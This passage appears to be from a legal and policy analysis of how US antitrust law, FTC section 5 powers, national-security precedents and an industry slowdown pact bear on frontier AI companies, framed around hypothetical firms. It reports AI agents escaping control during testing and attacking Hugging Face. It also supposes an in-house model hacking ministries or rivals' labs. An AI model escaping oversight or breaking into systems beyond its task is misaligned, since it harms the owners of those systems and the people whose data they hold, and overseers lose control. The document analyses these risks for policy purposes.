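An enforcer with a valid claim has more room, because it can negotiate settlement terms that go beyond the harm it alleged. In July 2026, twelve states sued to stop Paramount from buying Warner Bros. Discovery, alleging harm in film distribution and cable television. According to Skadden, the settlement also requires an independent editorial board of journalists for CBS and CNN, which has little to do with competition in either market. Paramount accepted this condition because it wanted the merger, and no judge held that antitrust law protects editorial independence. Enforcers who challenged Version B's acquisitions could likewise ask it to guarantee supply to the armed forces or allow outside tests of its in-house models. They would have no such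 leverage over Version A until it tried to buy another company.

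## Could the Federal Trade Commission act under its broader powers?

The FTC might not have to wait for Version A to buy another company. Section 5 of the FTC Act is broader than the Sherman and Clayton Acts. It has prohibited "unfair methods of competition" since 1914 and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938. Congress added the second prohibition after the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from acting against the seller of a dubious slimming remedy because nobody had shown that the advertising hurt competing sellers. Neither prohibition requires a monopoly, so Version A's 30% market share wouldn't by itself defeat a case.

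### How far "unfair methods of competition" goes

The broadest reading of the competition half comes from *Sperry and Hutchinson* (1972). The company sold trading stamps to shops, which gave them to customers to exchange for gifts. When other businesses began swapping one brand's stamps for another's, Sperry and Hutchinson sued to shut them down. The FTC ordered it to stop, but an appeals court set the order aside because the company hadn't violated the letter or spirit of antitrust law. The Supreme Court held that the FTC's power wasn't limited to such violations. It compared the FTC to a court of equity, which can weigh fairness as well as legal rules, and said the agency could consider "public values" beyond those in the antitrust laws. An enforcer worried about Version A might argue that democratic government is such a value. But the Court didn't reinstate the FTC's order, because the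 agency had defended it only on antitrust grounds.

Appeals courts were less generous to the FTC in the 1980s. In a 1980 case, the publisher of the standard guide to airline schedules had refused to list small commuter airlines' connecting flights alongside those of the big carriers. The FTC thought this was arbitrary and hurt the commuter airlines. The court ruled for the publisher, which didn't compete with any airline. It reasoned that a ruling for the FTC would let the agency second-guess any decision by a monopolist that affected competition in some other business.

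In the *Ethyl* case (1984), the FTC objected that the way four makers of lead additives for petrol announced and quoted their prices made it easier for them to charge the same amount. It didn't claim they had agreed to do so. The court held that without an agreement, the FTC needed at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. It also said businesses should have "an inkling as to what they can lawfully do". In Version A, the company's lawyers would rely on this decision, because the company has good reasons to keep its best model in-house, including safety.

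In 2015 the FTC adopted a policy statement that tied section 5's ban on unfair methods of competition to consumer welfare. Under Lina Khan, the FTC (2021) withdrew the statement, saying it had constrained the agency. In *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, Khan argued that Congress had created "new law" in 1914 and not just a new agency. The replacement statement, issued in November 2022, extends section 5 to unfair conduct that tends "to negatively affect competitive conditions" (quoted in the National Law Review).

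Under the 2022 statement, the FTC looks for conduct that is coercive, exploitative, deceptive or abusive in some similar way, and that tends to harm competition. Strong evidence of one element can make up for weaker evidence of the other. The FTC doesn't have to define a market, prove market power or show that the harm has already occurred. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *What Does the New Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Mean for Antitrust?* criticizes this approach for abandoning the consumer welfare standard, which is a mostly accurate description.

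It is unclear whether the Commission still follows this statement. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept the 2023 merger guidelines, but that decision didn't cover section 5. The uncertainty matters less because the statement doesn't bind courts or even the FTC's own administrative law judge, according to JD Supra. A majority of commissioners can also replace it at any time. An enforcer who relied on it would still have to persuade a judge that *Ethyl* was wrong or didn't apply.

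### What the competition half adds for the example firm

The FTC's broader powers threaten Version B most, because of its exclusive deals for computing power. In a 1966 case against the Brown Shoe Company, the Supreme Court let the FTC stop a programme that gave hundreds of independent shoe shops benefits for concentrating on Brown's shoes and not stocking competing lines. The FTC didn't have to prove that the programme would substantially lessen competition, because section 5 allows it to stop a restraint at an early stage. The FTC could use the same argument against Version B's contracts with data-centre operators, even though Version B has only 35% of the market. The case is old, though, and judges have since become more careful about condemning exclusive deals.

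Section 5 might also cover "acquihires" because, unlike merger law, it isn't limited to acquisitions of shares or assets. The 2022 statement's list of possible violations includes buying a future competitor and making a series of small deals that would each be lawful alone. If Version B hired away the research teams of five start-ups in two years, the FTC could try to challenge all five deals together.

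For Version A, the FTC would first have to identify a "method of competition", which in the 2022 statement means something a company does in the marketplace, not a market condition such as high concentration. Version A gained its lead through hiring and research, which are fair methods of competition. Using the in-house model to break into a rival's laboratory would be an unfair method. Breaking into a ministry probably wouldn't be, since even under the 2022 statement, a company is unlikely to be competing unfairly just because it saves money by violating a general law, such as a tax law.

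The company's threat to the defence minister in Version C is coercive, but coercion alone isn't enough for the FTC to act if the bill the company wants dropped has nothing to do with its competitors. The FTC would have a much better case if the bill would have paid for a second supplier.

### Harm to consumers

The other half of section 5 doesn't require any effect on competition. During the 1970s, the FTC often decided what was unfair by asking what offended public policy, and in 1978 it proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Congress thought this went too far and cut back the agency's powers. In 1994 it wrote a definition into the FTC Act. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if three things are true:

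- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

The FTC may treat established public policies as evidence, but they can't be the primary basis for its decision.

Suppose Version A runs its best model with weak safeguards. The model gets out during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and copies the records of two million patients from a hospital group. If each patient loses $5 on average to fraud, the total is $10 million, and the FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Patients can't avoid the injury, since they don't choose which AI companies run tests. The FTC would compare the harm with the cost of better safeguards, not with the value of the whole model, even if the company argued that its model speeds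 up research that benefits everyone.

These patients' injuries would count even though they were never Version A's customers. In 2010 an appeals court upheld a case against a website that let people create cheques without properly checking whose bank account they were using, although most victims had never dealt with the website. In 2015 another court allowed the FTC to sue the Wyndham hotel group for poor computer security after hackers stole guests' card details. A company can therefore be liable for carelessness that lets someone else do the damage, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant any harm. Because the definition includes injuries that are only likely, the FTC could in principle sue before the model got out.

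This is the first legal route that reaches Version A without waiting for it to buy or sabotage a rival. But it depends on Version A being careless, and the main worry is that Version A might be in full control of a very capable system. If it guards the model perfectly and uses it to plan a lobbying campaign, no consumer is injured in any way the FTC usually counts. The FTC couldn't get around this by arguing mainly that a private company shouldn't be able to overpower a legislature, because the public policy rule lets it cite election law or the criminal law on hacking only as supporting evidence.

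Deception is simpler to prove. The FTC has to show that a company made a claim or left out a fact in a way that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something important to their choices. If the company in Version A falsely advertises that it never runs a model without outside safety tests, the FTC can sue even if nothing has gone wrong. The case would penalize the false claim but wouldn't restrict the model. A company that said nothing about its in-house model would be harder to sue, unless its silence made its other claims misleading.

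The FTC also has to write an order that a company can follow. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, because the order required a reasonable data-security programme without specifying which practices to stop or change. An order requiring Version A to keep its model "under reasonable control" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would need to name particular precautions, such as cutting test systems off from the internet.

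### How judges now read old statutes

An ambitious FTC might argue that "unfair" is vague enough to cover dangerous private power, and that Congress left the agency to decide what the word covers. Two Supreme Court decisions make this argument much harder. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's use of an old provision of the Clean Air Act to push electricity companies from coal towards other sources. The Court held that an agency claiming an extraordinary power over a major political and economic question must point to clear authorization from Congress. A claim that a 1914 law lets the FTC limit what AI systems can do seems like the kind of claim the Court had in mind.

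*Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice, begun in 1984, of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The FTC could reasonably reply that Congress sometimes deliberately gives an agency discretion by using a broad word, as the Court accepted, and that "unfair" is a good candidate. Even then, a judge would decide where the discretion ends, with *Ethyl* and the 1994 definition as guides.

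The FTC tested these limits in 2024, when it issued a rule banning nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A federal judge in Texas struck it down, holding that Congress hadn't given the FTC power to make substantive rules about unfair methods of competition, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. Ferguson, then a commissioner, had voted against the rule and argued that the FTC lacked the authority to make it. If he now claimed a broader power over AI, he would have to explain how that fits with his earlier position.

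Individual cases are safer than rules, since a ruling against one company for one breach doesn't reorganize an industry. A case about Version A's leaky test systems would resemble the Wyndham case, and a court would be unlikely to call it a major question. A court would be much more likely to do so if the FTC asked it to cap Version A's research.

### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

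The FTC is now using the consumer half of section 5 to investigate AI companies. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed an investigation that it had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major US regulatory action since the reports of AI agents escaping control. The Indian Express, citing a person with knowledge of the inquiry, reports that the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The same person said that the inquiry rests on the laws against unfair and deceptive practices.

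On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic compulsory demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. Its 2023 inquiry into OpenAI opened with a 20-page letter. The new demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering deception as well as unfairness, since it could compare the companies' promises with their incident records. The listed topics do not include exclusive contracts, acquisitions or market shares.

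The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported on October 26. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but wouldn't confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. As of November 4, the FTC had brought no case against either company and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the investigation could lead to large costs and changes to its models' design.

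METR, the nonprofit where Ajeya Cotra works, is also part of the investigation. Infobae describes it as a group that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their agents. The FTC Act mostly covers for-profit businesses, so METR is more likely to be a source of evidence than a defendant.

Ferguson has already hinted at his view of responsibility. He dislikes treating AI systems as if they were people, and said in September that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that logs of the incidents showed the systems following instructions, not acting by themselves. This is doubtful for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI hadn't told its agents to break into anything. But it may not affect liability much, because a company that runs an agent without adequate safeguards can be responsible whether or not the agent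 was following instructions.

States have moved faster than the FTC. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT harms children. California sued in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, California's complaint cites the Hugging Face attack and accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. These suits will probably test the consumer-harm theory before the FTC does.

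For the worry about Version A, the investigation may matter most for what the FTC learns. Outsiders can't easily see how capable an unreleased model is, and the FTC might learn some of that from its 50 pages of questions about incidents and safeguards. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. It used this power for its study of cloud partnerships, and again on October 28, 2026, when it gave nine companies 45 days to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. It could use the same power to ask AI companies about the systems they keep in-house. It might have no power to act on the facts it collected, but it could pass them to Congress or publish some of them.

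### Who controls the Commission

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, no more than three can belong to the same party, and the law allowed the president to fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these reasons. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

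The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026. It held that the FTC exercises executive power, that this power belongs to the president, and that he must therefore be able to fire its commissioners at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Court had protected an FTC commissioner from President Franklin Roosevelt. The Commission now has two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. Trump has nominated a third Republican, Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*.

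A president who dislikes an AI company could now use the FTC against it. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned, in an opinion no other justice joined, that a business out of favour might survive one agency's investigation only to face a new rule from the FTC and a prosecution under yet another agency's rules. The Court had the same worry in 1935, when it said, in a line *A President Unbound* recalls, that the power to fire commissioners would have a "coercive influence" on them. A vaguer offence increases the risk, and the majority itself described the idea of unfair or deceptive acts as "startlingly abstract".

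The opposite danger seems at least as serious when the target is political power. An agency is badly placed to check a company's power over the government when it answers to the person the company most wants to influence. Suppose Version A's model helps the company win over the president, or the company spends enough on his party. Before 2025, it would also have had to worry about commissioners he couldn't fire. Now he can tell the FTC to drop the case and replace anyone who refuses. The company in Version C has even more leverage, because the president commands the armed forces that depend on it.

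The majority would answer that voters can hold a president responsible for what the FTC does, whereas nobody elects commissioners. That argument is partly persuasive here, because if a company could coerce the state, most people would probably want an elected president to deal with it rather than two or three commissioners with fixed terms. But presidential elections come only every four years, and the argument assumes that voters can see what the company and the president are doing.

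There is little sign so far that politics is driving the AI investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic both received the long demands, although they support opposite sides in the fight over AI regulation. Still, the FTC is close to the White House. Ferguson co-leads a presidential task force on AI, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulating it. According to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the FTC's October orders on pricing call AI "Super Intelligence", which is Trump's preferred term.

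Congress could restore some distance between the president and the FTC without limiting the president's power to fire people. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners before an agency can act, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. Either rule would make it harder to misuse the FTC against a company, but also easier for a company's allies to block a case. Neither would help if the president wanted the FTC to do nothing. State attorneys general could still sue then, because they don't answer to the president, but only within the limits of their states' consumer protection and antitrust laws.

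## Do antitrust cases take account of national security and public safety?

The worry about the example firm is mainly about security. Judges have heard arguments about public danger in antitrust cases before, usually from defendants. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members, about 69,000 engineers, to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners on bridges and buildings, and that people could die. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 without deciding whether price competition would endanger the public.

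Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad", because Congress had already answered it. Judges may ask only how a restraint affects competition. Stevens thought that exempting dangerous products would practically repeal the Act, since cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made. A professional body can still have ethical rules that help competition work, such as a ban on deceptive bids.

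The Court took the same position in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when college athletes challenged limits on education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, asked for lenient treatment, arguing partly that it served social goals in higher education. All nine justices refused, and the Court said such requests should go to Congress. It did consider the NCAA's claim that fans prefer amateur sport, because that claim concerns what buyers want.

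Version B therefore couldn't defend its exclusive deals by saying that its competitors are careless and shouldn't have more computing power. Two AI companies also couldn't defend a merger by arguing that one cautious laboratory would be safer than two racing each other. Version A doesn't need a safety defence for keeping its best model in-house, because it made that decision alone and the law doesn't require it to sell the model.

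### Could a plaintiff argue from danger?

If judges may look only at competition, an enforcer can't win a case by showing that a company might attack a ministry. The Court rejected the engineers' argument mainly because they wanted less competition than Congress had chosen. That reason applies less clearly to an enforcer who complains that Version B's contracts will leave the country with one AI supplier, because she wants more competition, as Congress did. She still couldn't use the danger of an attack as a separate ground for liability, because it isn't evidence that anyone has restrained competition.

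She would do better to describe security as something buyers want. The armed forces, for example, will pay for a system that is hard to hack and a supplier that won't fail them in a war. If Version B's conduct leaves them with a less secure system or no second supplier, they have lost quality, which counts as harm under the consumer welfare standard. This argument would help in a case against Version C if it became the sole supplier by shutting others out. It wouldn't help against Version A, because the ministry that Version A might attack wouldn't be harmed as a buyer.

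Security can also affect a case without changing what counts as a violation. Officials choose which cases to bring and when to settle, and judges consider the public interest when they decide whether to issue or delay an order. In most of the American cases where security mattered, it influenced one of these decisions.

### Standard Oil's deals with I.G. Farben

The clearest example of national security helping an antitrust enforcer is the 1942 case against Standard Oil of New Jersey over its agreements with Germany's I.G. Farben. From 1929, the agreements largely left oil to Standard and chemicals, including synthetic rubber, to I.G. Farben. Standard shared its research on one kind of synthetic rubber, but I.G. Farben, under pressure from the Nazi government, withheld its know-how on another.

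By March 1942, Japan was capturing the South-East Asian plantations that supplied most of America's natural rubber. Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman that Standard Oil of New Jersey's agreements with the German company IG Farben had delayed synthetic rubber production in the United States. Standard denied this and said the agreements had brought valuable German technology to America. Standard and the other defendants in the antitrust case paid fines totalling $50,000, and Standard agreed to license the patents royalty-free during the war.

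Security concerns strengthened enforcement in this case. The shortage made the case a public scandal and made free licences urgent. But the alleged violation was that competitors had divided up a market, which is illegal whatever the product, so Arnold didn't have to prove that the agreements had endangered the country.

The war weakened enforcement elsewhere. In the same month, President Roosevelt approved an arrangement that let the War and Navy Departments ask the Justice Department to postpone antitrust cases that might interfere with war production. Congress later suspended the time limit for bringing such cases, so companies wouldn't escape because of the delay.

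### The Defense Department and AT&T

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, to make it give up its equipment manufacturer, Western Electric. AT&T was also a major military contractor, and Western Electric managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Defense Department asked for the case to be postponed. The following year Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general that separating the companies would damage national defence. A House subcommittee later found that AT&T had supplied a draft of the letter.

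AT&T kept Western Electric in the 1956 settlement, though it had to license its patents and stay out of most other businesses. Security concerns clearly weakened enforcement in this case. The Defense Department may have sincerely feared disruption, but it depended on AT&T for advice about how bad the disruption would be. The armed forces would have the same problem in Version C, because enforcers would naturally ask them whether a case against the company was safe, and they would probably need the company's advice to answer.

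The Defense Department intervened again in 1981, during the trial of a second antitrust case against AT&T. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger argued that the military relied on a single integrated telephone network, and his department wanted the Justice Department to drop the case. William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, refused. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and the settlement required those companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

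This time, national security concerns affected one term of the settlement but didn't prevent the company's breakup. The Defense Department's argument was at least as plausible as it had been in the 1950s, so the different outcome was probably due largely to Baxter and to President Reagan's willingness to let him continue. An enforcer pursuing Version C would need similar support from the president.

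### The Pentagon as a customer

In defence mergers the Pentagon is usually the main buyer, and often the only one. The antitrust agencies therefore ask for its opinion, much as they would ask supermarkets about a merger of food manufacturers. This makes security part of an ordinary antitrust case, but it doesn't always make enforcement tougher.

After the Cold War, the Pentagon wanted consolidation. Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives at a dinner in 1993 that shrinking budgets couldn't support them all. A 2022 Defense Department report counted five major aerospace and defence contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s. But the Pentagon had begun to worry about consolidation by 1998, when it supported the Justice Department's suit to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. In 2001 it opposed a merger between the only two builders of nuclear submarines. In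 2022 the FTC sued to stop Lockheed from buying Aerojet Rocketdyne, the last independent American supplier of missile propulsion systems. The companies abandoned all three deals.

The most worrying precedent for Version C is United Launch Alliance, a joint venture between Boeing and Lockheed. They were the only two companies launching the government's larger military satellites, and in 2006 they wanted to combine their rocket businesses. The FTC concluded that the venture would harm competition. But the Defense Department said more reliable access to space was worth the loss of competition, and the FTC allowed the venture with conditions. The Air Force didn't certify SpaceX as an alternative for these launches until 2015.

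If Version C tried to buy the only other company whose AI system the military has cleared, the Pentagon might object, as it did with submarines, because it would lose bargaining power and a fallback. Or it might support the purchase to get the best possible system soon, and then depend on one company for years. Its preference as a customer could differ from the public's interest in keeping military power under democratic control.

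### Qualcomm, Juniper and competition with China

In more recent cases, security officials have worried more about losing a technological race with China than about the next war. In May 2019 a federal judge ruled for the FTC against Qualcomm, which refused to sell modem chips to phone makers that hadn't licensed its patents. She ordered the company to renegotiate licences and license its patents to rival chipmakers. The Justice Department then took the unusual step of opposing the FTC in the appeals court. It submitted statements from the Defense and Energy Departments, which feared that the order would cut Qualcomm's research spending and weaken American leadership in 5G.

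The court suspended the most important parts of the order in August 2019, and mentioned national security concerns when it weighed the public interest. A year later it ruled for Qualcomm on ordinary antitrust grounds, holding that the company had no duty to license its rivals and hadn't unlawfully restrained competition. Security concerns helped delay the order, but they weren't the reason Qualcomm won.

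Security's role was less clear when Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The Justice Department sued in January 2025, alleging that the combined company and Cisco would together have more than 70% of the American market for wireless networks in large workplaces. It settled in June, shortly before trial. HPE agreed to sell a small networking business and license some of Juniper's software. Axios reported that intelligence officials had pressed for a settlement because they wanted a stronger American competitor to China's Huawei.

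The department fired two senior antitrust officials soon afterwards. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that well-connected lobbyists had influenced the settlement, and a group of state attorneys general later intervened in the court's review of it. Security concerns probably weakened enforcement, but outsiders can't easily tell how much they mattered compared with lobbying. Officials who cite intelligence to justify a settlement can keep their evidence secret, so they can easily give security as the reason even when they have another one.

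### Would a national champion make the country safer?

The concern about Huawei is part of a broader argument for national champions, large companies that a government protects so they can compete with foreign ones. In September 2021, twelve former national security officials used this argument in a letter asking Congress to slow antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. They feared that China would take the lead if the United States weakened its own companies.

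The argument is stronger for AI than for markets such as online shopping. Four companies that each have a quarter of the country's computing power might produce weaker frontier models than one company that has all of it. A Chinese lead in AI-driven cyberattacks could also endanger Americans more than a lead by Version A, which can at least be sued and whose staff are subject to American law.

Ganesh Sitaraman (2020), a law professor, replied in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*. He argues that competition produces more innovation than protecting an incumbent, and that public spending on research is a better way to keep up with China. He also points to defence contracting, where consolidation has left the government dependent on a few suppliers. He thinks the Chinese government has leverage over companies that earn money in China or hope to. That last point is weaker for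 OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't offer their models in China.

Dakota Foster and Zachary Arnold, in a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked how breakups would affect the Pentagon's access to AI. They expected breakups to change how AI develops, including military AI. But a capable domestic company doesn't help the Pentagon if it won't work with it. In 2018, for example, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage after its employees protested.

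In the cases that worry Cotra, the main weakness of the national champion argument is the assumption that a company's capabilities belong to the country. If Version A's in-house model can get into a foreign ministry's network, it can probably get into an American one too, and whether it does depends on the company. A government that wanted a champion against China would also need some way to control it. The AT&T case suggests that the more a government relies on a company, the harder it is for the government to control it through antitrust law.

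Anyone who argues from scale also has to explain why several companies have stayed within a few months of one another at the frontier. For now, the United States seems to have both strength and dispersed power. The choice between them will be much harder if the gap widens and only the largest company can train the best models.

### An agreement to slow down

In 2026 the leading AI companies revived the engineers' argument that competition could be dangerous. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he worried that AI systems were accelerating the development of their successors faster than safety research could keep up, and he cited the July attack on Hugging Face. He wanted companies to take enough time to test and safeguard their best models before releasing them or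 using them to train new ones.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The companies would then coordinate their pace, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Amodei wrote that for the companies to talk to one another, the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but wouldn't have to take part in them (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

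Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and say a coordinated slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is very close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

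According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Both positions follow existing law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements and *Noerr* protects joint lobbying.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to bring in independent evaluators, but endorsing an idea isn't the same as promising competitors to delay a model. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several laboratories, which said competitive pressure was too strong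 for any company to slow down alone. This is evidence that the companies had a motive to coordinate, but it also suggests that they hadn't yet done so.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has since made a statement that is more useful to the plaintiffs. He said on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. If the companies discussed release dates or the size of training runs, their internal messages could turn a weak case into a strong one, but if they discussed only hacking threats and test methods, those discussions would help their defense.

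The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. They sued less than a week after the essay, when a slowdown could hardly have affected the models they were using. To show a later loss, they would have to compare the models they had with models that nobody had released.

If they did prove an agreement to slow capability research, however, *Professional Engineers* would make it very hard to defend. The companies could try the NCAA's approach and argue that customers want safer AI, so the agreement improves the product. This argument might work for a shared testing standard. It would work badly for an agreement to delay more capable models, especially if the main benefit was to protect people who weren't customers. The case looks weak on the public facts but rests on a solid legal principle. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on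 November 8, describes the case as a new lawsuit and reports no ruling.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work, and many antitrust specialists agree that such work is already legal. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, as saying the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Lina Khan similarly said there was "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern.

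The best precedent for AI companies that want to share safety information is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies said that companies can usually share technical information about threats, such as the signature of a piece of malware, without breaking antitrust law. An AI company could similarly warn its competitors that a certain kind of test lets agents reach the internet. But the agencies distinguished technical information from information about prices, output or business plans. Their statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on when to release a model or how capable it should be.

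The specialists are therefore right about most safety work, including Amodei's first step, which each company can take alone. They haven't shown that his second step would be legal if it meant agreeing on a pace. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, is more optimistic. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight, give the companies more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

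One existing route is a business review, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. But the department's approval doesn't stop private parties from suing for triple damages, as the subscribers did. Another route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages for registered joint research. Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial, and it was written to help competitors do research together rather than limit it.

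The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits if they follow the agreed plan. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An agreement to slow AI would be an unusual use of it, and President Trump seems unlikely to support one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he called fears that AI will take over the world or destroy humanity "a HOAX".

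The companies do have reason to complain about unclear rules. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one when *The “Safety” Cartel*, an aicentral newsletter critical of the laboratories' cooperation, described the gap. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance.

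### Safety or protection from competitors?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of the AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption. Speaking for himself, he said in September that regulation combined with an exemption could protect them from challengers. Some smaller competitors agree. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

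The scope of the companies' request matters a great deal. Amodei's essay requested a narrow waiver for conversations, which would let companies compare risks. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That would let them limit one another's products, which is what cartels normally do.

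A slowdown could nonetheless reduce the danger from Version A more directly than any antitrust case against it. If all the leading companies held AI progress to twice today's pace instead of ten times, a three-month lead would equal six months of progress at today's rate instead of thirty. Governments would be more likely to have a choice of comparable systems and would have more time to test them. An antitrust ruling that stopped the companies from agreeing to slow down could let Version A widen its lead.

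But this works only if Version A slows down. It could sign the agreement and hold back public releases but continue its research in-house, and its lead would grow while its competitors kept their word. Embedded evaluators could make such cheating harder, so Amodei's second step arguably depends on his first. If only the leaders have to slow down, smaller companies can catch up and power becomes more dispersed. But if the leaders persuade the government to impose the same limits or expensive tests on everyone, challengers may never catch up, as Gomez and Ferguson fear.

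### The bill in Congress

A bill in Congress predates Amodei's essay. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks (CATS) Act on July 23, 2026, and a House version followed the same day. The bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from their models.

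The bill would also cover more than information sharing. PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* summarizes it as allowing companies to coordinate limited delays or restrictions in response to defined security risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or made the risks worse. The bill might cover an agreement to hold back models for a few weeks while companies fixed a newly discovered flaw, but it seems much less likely to cover an open-ended agreement to slow the whole field.

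The bill's supporters include Google, the Software & Information Industry Association, which is a trade group, and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Encode AI's co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, said in a release from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good argument for the bill's information-sharing part even if current law already permits most such sharing, because cautious lawyers may advise a company to say nothing.

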